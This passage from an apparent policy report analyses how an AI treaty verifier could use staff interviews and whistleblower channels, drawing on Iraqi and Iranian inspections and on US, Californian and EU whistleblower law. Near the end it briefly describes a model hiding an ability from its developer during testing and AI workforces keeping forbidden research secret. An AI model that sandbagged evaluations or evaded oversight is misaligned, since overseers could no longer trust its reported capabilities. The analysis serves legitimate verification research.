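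The evidence on companies in general is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that American companies manipulated their accounting estimates more and more until 2002, and much less after the Act. But companies also began to manipulate their profits more through business decisions that are harder for an auditor to challenge, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found in 2007 that investors barely reacted to whether large companies' executives certified their accounts in the summer of 2002. The Act also changed the rules for auditors and boards, so neither result isolates the effect of the signature.

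Treaty drafters should expect the same kind of displacement. An executive who has to certify that no run exceeded a limit could approve several smaller runs instead and sign truthfully, so the certification has to cover the total compute used for each model.

Scher would spread the duty more widely by having at least five employees in different divisions state that no forbidden research is under way or planned. Scher considers the measure cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary, which could presumably find five loyal people to sign. The statements would still give the verifier five people to interview separately, and a cheating state would have to tell all five the secret or deceive them.

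### An interview, step by step

To check a declared datacenter with 400 staff, a verifier would begin with the complete staff list, including contractors, and choose the interviewees itself. It should question the people who signed the declaration and a random selection of others, since the inspected party will have prepared the signatories. If 20 of the 400 know about an undeclared project, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 80% of the time, though that person may say nothing.

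The interviewer must then check whether these people really do the jobs on the list. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at publications and social media, asking questions that someone in the role should be able to answer, and checking whether the number of people in each role is normal for the industry. Technicians and guards rarely publish, so payroll and door-badge records would be more useful for them. A state could send impostors, but each one would be another person who knew about the deception.

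The interview setting should be as private as possible. Scher and Thiergart recommend neutral places and guarantees of safety. When the IAEA questioned a scientist at Baghdad Technical University in December 2002, it used a randomly chosen office without cameras or recording equipment, according to UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* (2002). The scientist still asked for an Iraqi witness. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a frightened employee would have trouble telling such an overseer from a minder, an official who sits in to keep people to the government's account.

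The two sides agree beforehand on what the interviewer may ask. "How many chips did you replace in May?" would be in scope, while "How does your company train its models?" would not. Baker and colleagues also propose that the two sides agree on what the interviewer may tell employees. The inspected party could then learn from its own staff whether an interviewer had pressed them for trade secrets.

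The declaration that employees have to check may be too sensitive to show to a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected party load it onto a personal computer, perhaps with training code and figures for how much compute each project received. The employee reads the parts that concern their own work, while one representative of each side sits in the room where neither can see the screen or the keyboard. This assures the verifier that the employee has read the text, the inspected party that the verifier hasn't, and the employee that their own side can't see what they are looking at.

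The verifier may also take a cryptographic hash from the computer. This is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the hash matches that of the sealed declaration the verifier already holds, the employee has read the real declaration and not a version written for the occasion.

The employee then says which entries are true, which are false and which they know nothing about. The third option helps expose unreliable answers, because a guard who confirms a compute budget is either guessing or following instructions. With the inspected party's agreement, the verifier could also insert a few false entries, such as a wrong number of generators, to see whether the electricians notice.

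Last, the interviewers compare the answers with one another and with the meter readings and delivery records. They should ask several people the same questions on the same day, before those people can talk to each other. If they find a discrepancy, they should talk to the people involved again before anyone makes an accusation.

The verifier needs interviewers who understand the answers. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Automated AI research makes this pay gap less of a problem, because if most of the people left to question are site managers, electricians, buyers and accountants, the verifier can hire interviewers from those trades and will need only a few AI specialists, mainly to question approvers.

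### Private interviews in Iraq, 2002–03

UN Security Council Resolution 1441, of November 2002, gave inspectors in Iraq some of the strongest rights any inspectors have had. UNMOVIC and the IAEA, which handled nuclear inspections, could interview anyone they chose without Iraqi officials present, and could take interviewees and their families abroad.

By 28 January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and held none, according to a press statement from the IAEA (2003). One man came with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness. The first interview without government monitors was with a biological weapons scientist on 6 February, as Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003) reported. On 7 March, Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that 10 of 38 people had accepted his terms, seven of them in the previous week. When the inspectors left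 Iraq later that month, they had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

The IAEA had a similar experience. Iraq gave it a list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme, with their current workplaces, and the IAEA interviewed 17 people in places it chose. At first they refused to talk without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but wanted the interviews taped, and eventually two accepted a private, untaped interview, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). A tape can protect interviewees who later need to prove to the government that they revealed nothing.

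Most of these interviews still helped significantly. By combining them with the list of staff, the IAEA worked out what many members of Iraq's former centrifuge group had done and where they had gone. Fewer than a third still worked for the company that had succeeded the group, and the group's core expertise had largely dispersed. This supported the agency's finding that there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

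Iraq gave UNMOVIC lists of people who, it said, had helped destroy its anthrax in 1991, but the inspectors left before they could question them. The lists were useful even without the interviews. Blix told the Security Council that if Iraq could still name everyone who took part in destroying its weapons, it must surely have records of what they destroyed.

UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reported that in June 2003, after the government had fallen, Blix told the Council that witnesses should no longer be afraid to say what they knew. American-led investigators then searched for more than a year and found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no serious effort to restart the nuclear programme. About three-quarters of UNMOVIC's requests for private interviews had failed even though Iraq had little left to hide. People refuse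 to speak alone with foreign inspectors because they fear their government, whether or not it is cheating, so a verifier should not treat a refusal as strong evidence of a violation.

### Iran's Physics Research Centre

In Iran, the IAEA could not choose whom it interviewed. The agency suspected that the Physics Research Centre, a military research body at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, had done early work towards nuclear weapons. Iran razed the site before inspectors first visited it in June 2004, saying that the land had to be returned to the city. The IAEA then had to rely largely on the centre's former managers and on records of what they had bought or tried to buy, including vacuum equipment, magnets and a balancing machine. These have ordinary uses but can also help to build centrifuges for enriching uranium.

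The IAEA asked to question two former heads of the centre. Iran let it meet one, a university professor, in early 2006. Iran said he had used his contacts to buy equipment for the university. The agency took samples from some of the vacuum equipment and found particles of highly enriched uranium, which led to two more years of questions. In February 2008 it judged that Iran's answers were not inconsistent with the stated use of the equipment, but it kept the question of the centre's role open.

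The other former head was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior scientist at the defence ministry. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on him in March 2007, noting that the IAEA had asked to interview him and Iran had refused. There is no public record of the agency interviewing him before his assassination in November 2020.

In 2012 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published an analysis of about 1,600 telexes from the early 1990s. They showed the centre ordering equipment through a university in Tehran, which cast doubt on the innocent explanation but did not settle the matter. In 2015, more than a decade after its first visit to the site, the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on activities relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. An AI treaty would need to give the verifier the right to choose whom it interviews,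 require the state to produce them within days, and make a refusal by the state a breach in itself.

### Minders, coaching, families and secrets

A minder in the room makes interviewees much less likely to volunteer a secret, but the interview can still be useful. Many questions are unlikely to seem dangerous to answer, such as which company delivered the racks or who was on duty on Tuesday night. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from PNNL, a US national laboratory, former inspectors describe learning to separate what interviewees had been ordered to say from what they seemed to be saying truthfully. One inspector never told anyone "you're lying", because the interviewee was on duty and deserved respect.

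Coaching did more damage. In the early 1990s Iraq often sent people it had briefed but who did not know the subject. They introduced contradictions by mistake, which wasted the inspectors' time. During one early inspection, some of the world's best centrifuge experts could not make sense of an Iraqi design. Iraq took two years to produce the man who understood it, and he cleared up the confusion in five minutes. In the same series, one inspector estimates that work that took about four years could have taken four months with the right people.

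AI systems would make it easier to coach employees for interviews. A government could have one write a cover story, rehearse it with each employee separately and correct any slips. The verifier's best tool is a question nobody has prepared for. Suppose five technicians have to support a false story about a delivery, and the interviewer asks which of four halls the racks went to first. If they have no agreed answer and each guesses at random, the chance that all five name the same hall is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. A well-coached technician will say "I don't remember", as would many honest technicians. That answer becomes suspicious only if the technicians remember everything in the cover story and nothing outside it.

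Fear for relatives is harder to overcome. Resolution 1441 allowed families to travel with interviewees, but some relatives would still have to stay behind. The inspector who avoided accusing people of lying expected little from interviews abroad because he thought the interviewees would have left their whole families behind. A verifier can reduce the danger by interviewing many people for the same length of time, so that nobody stands out, and by asking each person only for small facts. People who want to report a violation need a separate, safer route, through regular secure visits.

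Even an honest company will limit what it allows, to protect its trade secrets. Daley compares the problem with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities to spy, and the two sides eventually agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests. For AI, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests letting inspectors see enough to rule out an unauthorised training run, but not exactly what the computers are doing. It is easier to limit what inspectors learn from a power meter than from an interview with an engineer, who may reveal a valuable method while trying to help. Site managers and buyers are safer to interview, because most of them don't know any such methods.

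### Comparing accounts instead of watching faces

A person's manner in an interview is limited evidence, though interviewers are often tempted to judge by it. One Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors on centrifuges would start to sweat whenever he began on the party line, and they used to tease him and tell him to put his notes away. They could tell from his sweating that he was uncomfortable with the script, but not what the truth was.

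Most liars are less obvious. In 2006, the psychologists Bond and DePaulo combined the results of several hundred experiments and found that people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truthful statements, little better than tossing a coin. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a site is hiding a training run, and that its manager would lie only if it were. If the interviewer then decides that the manager is lying, the verifier's estimate should rise only to about 12%.

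Now suppose the manager says no chips have arrived since March, but a warehouse supervisor at a separate freight company describes delivering 200 racks in June. If such contradictions occurred at 5% of honest sites and 50% of cheating ones, the same verifier should raise its estimate from 10% to 53%. The 5% and 50% are invented, but there is good reason to expect a large difference between the two rates. Colleagues can easily agree on a story, and their employer can punish anyone who departs from it. But a cheat who wants the freight company's account to match must recruit its supervisor and alter its records, then do the same at the insurer and the chip supplier. A contradiction also gives the verifier something to check next, in this case 200 racks with serial numbers.

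Contradictions can have innocent explanations, and an unlikely story can be true. For a long time, inspectors in Iraq refused to believe that two teams whose work overlapped had never cooperated. Eventually the inspectors put both teams at one table and saw that the teams hated each other.

Lie detectors would not change this much. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two tests while spying for Moscow. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be worth following up, which is reasonable if the verifier has many other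 leads to compare it with. Baker and colleagues accept that much better lie detection could make interviews more robust, but don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

Even a perfect lie detector would only reveal whether people believed what they said. A cluster manager who accepted a cover story would pass, and so would an approver who relied on a false summary from an AI system. As AI systems take over more of the work, more of the people in charge will be able to give wrong answers that they believe. The warehouse supervisor's account would still contradict theirs, unless the same state owns both the freight company and the datacenter.

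## Whistleblower channels

A whistleblower can report a datacenter or training run that the verifier has never heard of, while an interviewer can ask only about things the verifier already has reason to wonder about. To make such a report, someone who has seen part of a violation must know that a rule forbids it and have evidence, a safe way to speak and a reason to take the risk.

The people left in AI development tend to fall short on different conditions. An electrician at a hidden cluster has seen the chips and cables but may not know that the site should appear in a declaration. An approver knows the limit on training runs and can open the file, but has a large salary to lose and may have helped cause the violation. If each of the four conditions held independently for half of the people who have seen something, only one in sixteen, about 6%, would be in a position to report. A reward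 generous enough to persuade everybody would double that to 12.5%, but it would achieve nothing in a country with no safe way to speak.

Knowledge of the rule is the easiest of these to supply. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) reports that SB 53, California's AI law, requires developers to post notices of whistleblower rights at work, inform new hires and send employees a yearly written notice that they must acknowledge. A treaty could require a similar notice with facts that staff can check, such as "this site has declared 50,000 chips and no generators". A hidden cluster would not post such a notice, so the verifier would have to reach its workers earlier, through trade unions, professional bodies and the press.

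### Visits to a secured building

Privacy tools such as the anonymising network Tor protect a message while it crosses the internet, but they don't help a technician whose employer has put a camera behind the desk or tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that a treaty require the inspected party to send relevant employees, at regular intervals, to a building that the verifier physically secures, perhaps a small office near their workplace. Because the visits would be routine, an employee could report a concern there without attracting attention by asking to go.

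Inside, the employee talks privately with the verifier's staff. Every visit lasts the same amount of time, whether or not the employee has anything to report, such as a hidden datacenter. Otherwise, guards could identify whistleblowers by timing the visits. At a site with 400 staff, half-hour visits four times a year would take 800 hours, only about half of one interviewer's working year. But the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider AWS each have around 100,000 employees, so Baker and colleagues suggest sending mainly the most relevant people and having employees who aren't closely watched report through Tor.

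The two sides also agree beforehand on what a whistleblower may reveal. A technician could describe a second server hall and explain how to find it, but could not hand over a copy of a model, its data or its code. This limit makes the scheme easier for a state to accept, but it often leaves the verifier with a lead and no proof.

Regular visits hide a whistleblower among the other visitors, but the inspected party can still narrow its suspects to the people who knew the secret. If inspectors ask to see the second hall a week after 30 people visited, the inspected party has 30 suspects. If they wait until all 400 have visited, it has 400. But if only six people had ever entered that hall, it has six suspects in either case. Automated AI research reduces the number of people who know any given fact. The verifier could disguise its reason by adding the hall to a round of randomly chosen inspections,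 or wait for power readings that justify an inspection on their own. Either would take time, and a training run may last only a few months.

The inspected party could also question its staff when they return, or send loyal employees with false reports to see where the inspectors go next. A treaty can forbid both, but a frightened technician cannot know whether the party will comply.

Some potential whistleblowers work outside the AI companies. To defeat monitoring built into chips, a state would probably need hardware security specialists, and there are few of them. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200, counting graduate students, and that the leading groups know each other. A verifier could realistically offer most of the leading specialists a chance to talk. These conversations will become less useful as AI systems get better at finding security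 flaws.

Baker and colleagues also list asylum among the possible incentives. In 1997, disarmament campaigners published a draft treaty to abolish nuclear weapons that included asylum for people who reported violations. But a whistleblower who needs asylum is usually still in the country, with a family. In 2012 the Chinese legal activist Chen Guangcheng escaped from house arrest and reached the US embassy in Beijing, but he could leave China only after the two governments had negotiated over him. A verifier would want safe passage agreed in advance, but a state that has just been caught violating the treaty has little reason to honour the agreement. An employee who can take the whole family abroad on holiday would do better to report from there.

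### Who has legal protection now

AI companies have sometimes made it financially risky for staff to criticise them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

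Legislators have had researchers and safety staff like these in mind, most clearly in California. SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*), protects "covered employees". The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes safety researchers but normally not technicians who replace chips, buyers or accountants, and it excludes contractors because they are not employees. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

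Under California's law, as published on FindLaw, a covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The report must concern a breach of the state's rules for AI developers or a danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A training run 10% above a treaty limit might not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, which might well include a secret state project. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, so even a covered employee would face long arguments about what a court could award.

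According to FindLaw, an older Californian law protects employees in any job who report a breach of local, state or federal law to a government agency or a superior. An electrician could rely on it if the treaty's limits were also federal law, which usually requires Congress to pass a statute. Even if that statute didn't mention whistleblowers, the older law would then protect many more people who report breaches of the limits.

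The European Union goes further. Since 2 August 2026 its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers employees, the self-employed, managers, shareholders, former staff and people who work for contractors and suppliers. They can also report a breach at another organisation they dealt with through work, so a loan officer or freight agent can report a customer. If an employer then dismisses them, it must prove that it had another reason. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, a duty that resembles a treaty declaration. A cluster manager who knew of an unreported model could therefore report it with protection. But the Act exempts AI that is only for military, defence or national security use, and much of the research done before a model reaches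 the market.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be almost as broad. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, in any job at almost any business. It would protect reports of a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no employment contract could remove these rights. The sponsors argue in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter AI staff from reporting concerns, even to Congress.

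| Law | Safety staff | Datacenter technicians | Contractors | Buyers and finance staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| California's general law, in force | For breaches of law | For breaches of law | Only as employees of a contractor | For breaches of law |
| EU directive with the AI Act, in force | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

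The technicians at Abilene work in Texas, many of them for Oracle or its contractors, so neither Californian law would normally help them. The federal bill would help them most, and its best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill. On 24 June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons submitted an amendment to the defence bill with protections that Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical to the original bill's. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among the amendments the Senate set aside for possible later debate. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a text from the full House with one from a Senate committee, so the two chambers had yet to agree. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year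 preemption of state laws*, 2026), which might weaken SB 53 before anything replaced it.

### Telling a foreign verifier

All these laws are designed for cases where an employer has done wrong and the authorities want to know. But the authorities may have ordered the training run that violates the treaty, and an employee who reported it to them would then only be warning the people responsible.

An employee who went to a foreign or international verifier would lose the protection. The Senate bill covers "lawful" acts of informing regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress or the employer, but mentions no foreign or international body. American trade secrets law similarly gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected crime. Passing the same secret to a foreign government can bring up to 15 years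 in prison for economic espionage, with heavier penalties if the information concerns national defence. Chinese law punishes people who supply state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations, usually with five to ten years in prison. Especially serious cases can bring a life sentence, and the gravest can bring the death penalty. In either country, an engineer could commit a serious crime by telling an inspector about an undeclared cluster.

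The EU has partly solved this problem among its own members. A French technician can report a breach of the AI Act to the European Commission in Brussels and still be protected by the directive in France. The Commission opened an online channel for these reports in November 2025. A treaty could copy this if each state's law named the verifier as a lawful recipient and exempted agreed kinds of information from secrecy rules. A state that planned to cheat could pass such a law and ignore it, but where courts are independent, a whistleblower could use the law as a defence.

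### Whether rewards work

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, if those penalties exceed $1 million. In 2023 it awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people, including $279 million to one person. Because awards are capped at 30%, Baker and colleagues infer that the penalties totaled at least $2 billion. These figures show that people with valuable information do come forward, though some might have done so without the money.

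In 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, the False Claims Act gives a whistleblower a share of whatever the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Whistleblowers also have reason to want compensation, since 82% of the employees whose names became public said their employer had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties.

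British financial regulators told Parliament in 2014 that they had found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. Later research mostly contradicts this. In 2021, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared American courts and found that where rulings made rewards easier to win, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits under the False Claims Act, and a larger share of those lawsuits ended in a settlement. That share should have fallen if the extra cases had been mostly worthless.

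Programmes that offer rewards receive many weak reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024, more than 14,000 from just two people. It made awards to 47 people that year, mostly for tips from earlier years. Half-hour visits would limit the volume, because one person could not make thousands of reports in person.

Deliberate lies are more dangerous. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States relied on his account in its case for the 2003 war. The laboratories did not exist, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made them up. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, warns that a fabricator like him can now use a language model to invent a career, an organisation chart and a steady supply of plausible secrets, with matching photographs.

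Baker and colleagues would discourage false reports by paying only for reports that the verifier can confirm independently. This helps, but large rewards still require strict checks. If an invented report had a 1% chance of passing, a $10 million reward would be worth $100,000 on average to a liar. A hidden cluster is easier to confirm than an accounting fraud, because inspectors who reach the building in time will find either thousands of chips or none. Withholding money wouldn't have stopped al-Janabi, who said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. A verifier therefore has to confirm a report before anyone acts on it, whether or not a reward was offered.

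A verifier should also not copy the SEC's percentages. If the reward grows with the violation, as it would under the American bill on chip smuggling, an insider gains by waiting while the training run continues. A reward that starts at a set amount and shrinks with every month of delay would encourage people to report early. The verifier would have to pay it quietly or abroad, since a technician who suddenly buys a large house is easy to identify.

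### The technician and the minister

Mordechai Vanunu worked at Israel's Dimona nuclear site from the late 1970s until 1985. He was a night-shift technician who had no part in designing weapons, but he worked in the underground plant that separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. American scientists had visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding that plant. Before he left, Vanunu smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs.

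In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu gave the Sunday Times in London his photographs of Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, where he had been an operator. Nuclear experts questioned him at length for the newspaper. He did not know how many bombs Israel had built, but he remembered the plant's flow rates and output, which the experts used to estimate its plutonium production. The newspaper concluded that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 bombs, far more than most outsiders had assumed. A datacenter technician's memory of chip counts and power readings would support the same kind of estimate for a hidden cluster.

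Vanunu had excellent evidence and a strong moral reason to speak, but no safe way to do it. A few days before the article appeared, an Israeli agent persuaded him to travel with her to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial, although he had gone to a newspaper and not to a foreign government. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in isolation. Since his release in 2004, Israel has repeatedly renewed a ban on his leaving the country.

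Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's military industries, including its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. In August 1995, after a feud within the ruling family, he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, who were Saddam's daughters. UN inspectors had already used purchase records to make Iraq admit producing biological agents, but Kamel could tell them about the whole programme.

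Much of the effect of his defection came before he had told the inspectors anything. Iraq's government assumed that he would reveal everything and hurried to do so first. It blamed him for hiding the truth and led inspectors to a chicken farm he owned, where they found crates with more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq also admitted to its biological bombs and warheads and revealed that in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to make a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel. A state that fears a defector may therefore confess to things the defector hasn't mentioned, particularly if it doesn't know how much the verifier has learned.

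When UN inspectors interviewed Kamel in Amman that month, he also told them that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 war, on his orders. The searches after 2003 largely confirmed this. In 2002, American officials cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq could hide, but did not mention this part of his account. A treaty body should keep a full record of what an informant has told it, including anything that favours the inspected party.

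Kamel found little support in exile. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon and went home, and within days members of his own clan killed him in a gun battle. A treaty can offer asylum, but it can't give a former minister a new position or stop him from going back.

### Whistleblowers and recruited spies

In August 1995 Kamel was a defector. Several governments wanted to question him, but he was under no agency's orders. A recruited spy stays in their job and works secretly for a foreign intelligence service, which chooses what to ask for and usually pays. A whistleblower decides alone to report a particular breach and, in a scheme like the one Baker and colleagues propose, uses a channel that their own government has accepted. A treaty can legalise whistleblowing because governments consent to it. Espionage is a crime nearly everywhere, as Mulligan notes, and no government will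 agree to it.

A verifier that mixes inspection with spying can lose the ability to do either. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used inspections by UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection body, to eavesdrop on Iraq. The reports did lasting damage to UNSCOM, and the Security Council had replaced it by the end of the year. If intelligence officers used the half-hour visits to recruit agents, the inspected party would have a good reason to stop the visits. Intelligence agencies can pass information to a verifier, but they should recruit their sources outside the visits.

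Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer writing in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. As AI makes satellite images and intercepted messages cheap to collect and process, they will give an intelligence service less of an advantage over its rivals. People will still know things no sensor can reach, such as what leaders intend or what is on a computer with no network connection.

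AI will also produce convincing fakes in bulk. A government could hide each real telephone call among ten fake ones. An eavesdropper couldn't identify the real call, but a person in the office might know which one took place. Finally, if AI makes electronic messages less trustworthy or helps to break encryption, people will have more reason to meet in person or leave packages for each other. Mulligan accepts that AI-controlled cameras and drones will make both more dangerous, but he thinks they will have limits. For example, a camera can't show which of the paper cups dropped in a city has a memory card inside.

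The argument is convincing for an intelligence service deciding where to spend its next dollar. But a verifier needs to know its overall chance of hearing about a violation, and Mulligan concedes that the total value of human intelligence falls as fewer people have access to secrets. If each source became twice as valuable while the number of people worth recruiting fell from 287 (the number of contributors to GPT-4) to 20, the total value would still fall by 86%.

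## Three violations worked through without researchers

How much a verifier loses when AI systems replace researchers depends on which rule a state breaks. The table is Baker and colleagues' list of who would know about each kind of violation, with the AI researchers and engineers removed. It adds what the remaining people know and how a verifier could reach them.

| Violation | Who is left | What they know | Best channel |
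|---|---|---|---|
| False declaration about a model | Officials and executives who ordered or coordinated it; anyone who helped to fool the monitoring equipment | That the declaration is false | Interviews with signatories and approvers |
| Forbidden research on a declared cluster | The same people, plus cluster managers | Which project had the chips, and for how long | Interviews checked against usage logs; routine visits |
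| Hidden cluster | Officials and helpers; builders, maintenance staff and guards; suppliers of chips, power and equipment; cluster designers; finance, procurement and legal staff | Location, size, power supply, price, recipient | Whistleblower channels open to contractors and foreigners; suppliers' records |

The original list includes researchers and engineers under every violation. Some work on the forbidden project, and others work on a permitted project that the company has altered to hide the forbidden one. Losing the second group is serious for a verifier, because the company may not have chosen them for their loyalty and they might notice that their project had supposedly used twice the compute they remembered. If AI systems run the permitted project too, no employee will remember how much compute it used.

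### The chance that somebody talks

The earlier formula for the chance of a leak gave every insider the same probability p of talking. If each has their own, the chance becomes 1 minus the product of everyone's chance of staying silent:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N).

David Robert Grimes used this kind of calculation in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret. In the later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, p is a rate per unit of time and covers both accidental and deliberate leaks. The length of a project therefore matters as much as the number of people. If 20 people each had a 1% chance of talking per year, a verifier would have a 5% chance of hearing about a three-month training run, but a 45% chance of hearing about a three-year project. Grimes acknowledged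 in *Correction* (2016) that the 2016 equation was wrong for groups whose size changes over time, but the error does not affect groups of constant size.

The numbers in this example are invented to compare the three violations. A company has 200 researchers, ten officials who know about the violation and ten people who manage its declared cluster. Each of these people has a 1% chance of talking over the life of the project. A hidden cluster also involves 550 builders, suppliers and finance staff, who know much less, so each has a 0.2% chance.

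| Violation | Insiders besides the researchers | Chance of a leak with 200 researchers | Chance without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declaration about a model | 10 officials | 88% | 10% |
| Forbidden research on a declared cluster | 10 officials, 10 cluster managers | 89% | 18% |
| Hidden cluster | 10 officials, 550 builders, suppliers and finance staff | 96% | 70% |

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a state's diversion of a significant amount of material. When the invented company has its researchers, the chance of detection comes close to that for all three violations. Without them, each of the 20 people at the declared cluster would need an 11% chance of talking for the chance of detection to reach 90%.

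Different guesses would change all these percentages, but the order is less sensitive to them. Without researchers, the hidden cluster remains the most likely violation to leak as long as each of the 550 people has more than about a 1 in 5,500 chance of talking. This helps a verifier, because a hidden cluster is also the violation that instruments are worst at finding.

### A false declaration about a model

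Suppose a treaty forbids the release of any model that scores above a set level on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and a company reports a score below that level for a model that scored above it. When people did the research, the engineers who trained and tested the model would have known the report was false. When AI research is automated, AI systems run the test and write the report, so the only people who know the truth may be the executives who decided to lie and an approver who read the original file.

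The verifier's best chance is to interview the approver about the declared results. This works only if the approver read the results before someone changed them.

Baker and colleagues expected that a state would need AI researchers, perhaps including some with unusual low-level programming skills, to deceive monitoring software. AI systems could increasingly do that work, though tampering with the monitoring hardware would probably still require human specialists.

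A declared score could also be false without anyone lying. Scher notes that evaluators lack techniques that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model hid an ability from its developer, the executives would declare a false score in good faith, and no interview or reward could reveal the ability.

Technical monitoring would therefore have to establish almost everything about the model. The verifier would need evidence that the model came from the declared training run, that it is the same model the company uses, and that its test results are correct. To get this evidence, the verifier would have to repeat parts of the training and the tests on chips it trusts. Scher also suggests regular outside tests, since any improvement in a model would need an explanation while a treaty restricts both compute and research. But nobody can yet predict reliably how much a given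 amount of compute, data or research will improve a model, so a surprising score would be enough to justify an investigation but not to accuse anyone of a violation.

### Forbidden research on a declared cluster

If a treaty banned research into making AI systems better at AI research, a company could still do it on a small part of a declared cluster, under the name of a permitted project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that AI workforces could make large engineering projects much cheaper to keep secret, and rates a secret burst of AI-driven progress inside a company as somewhat unlikely but plausible. To keep human researchers quiet, a company has to vet them, separate them from their colleagues and keep them happy after they leave. AI researchers don't need these measures because they won't resign and talk to a journalist, and the company can run as many copies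 of them as its chips allow.

The officials know the project's real purpose, but if the cluster managers believed its cover story, their answers may match the usage logs and reveal nothing.

Small experiments are even harder for these people to notice. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with around half of the new methods using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, which is less than 0.01% of the capacity of a cluster of 100,000 such chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a company that wants to use its discoveries will usually have to test them at a scale that a manager might notice or a meter might detect.

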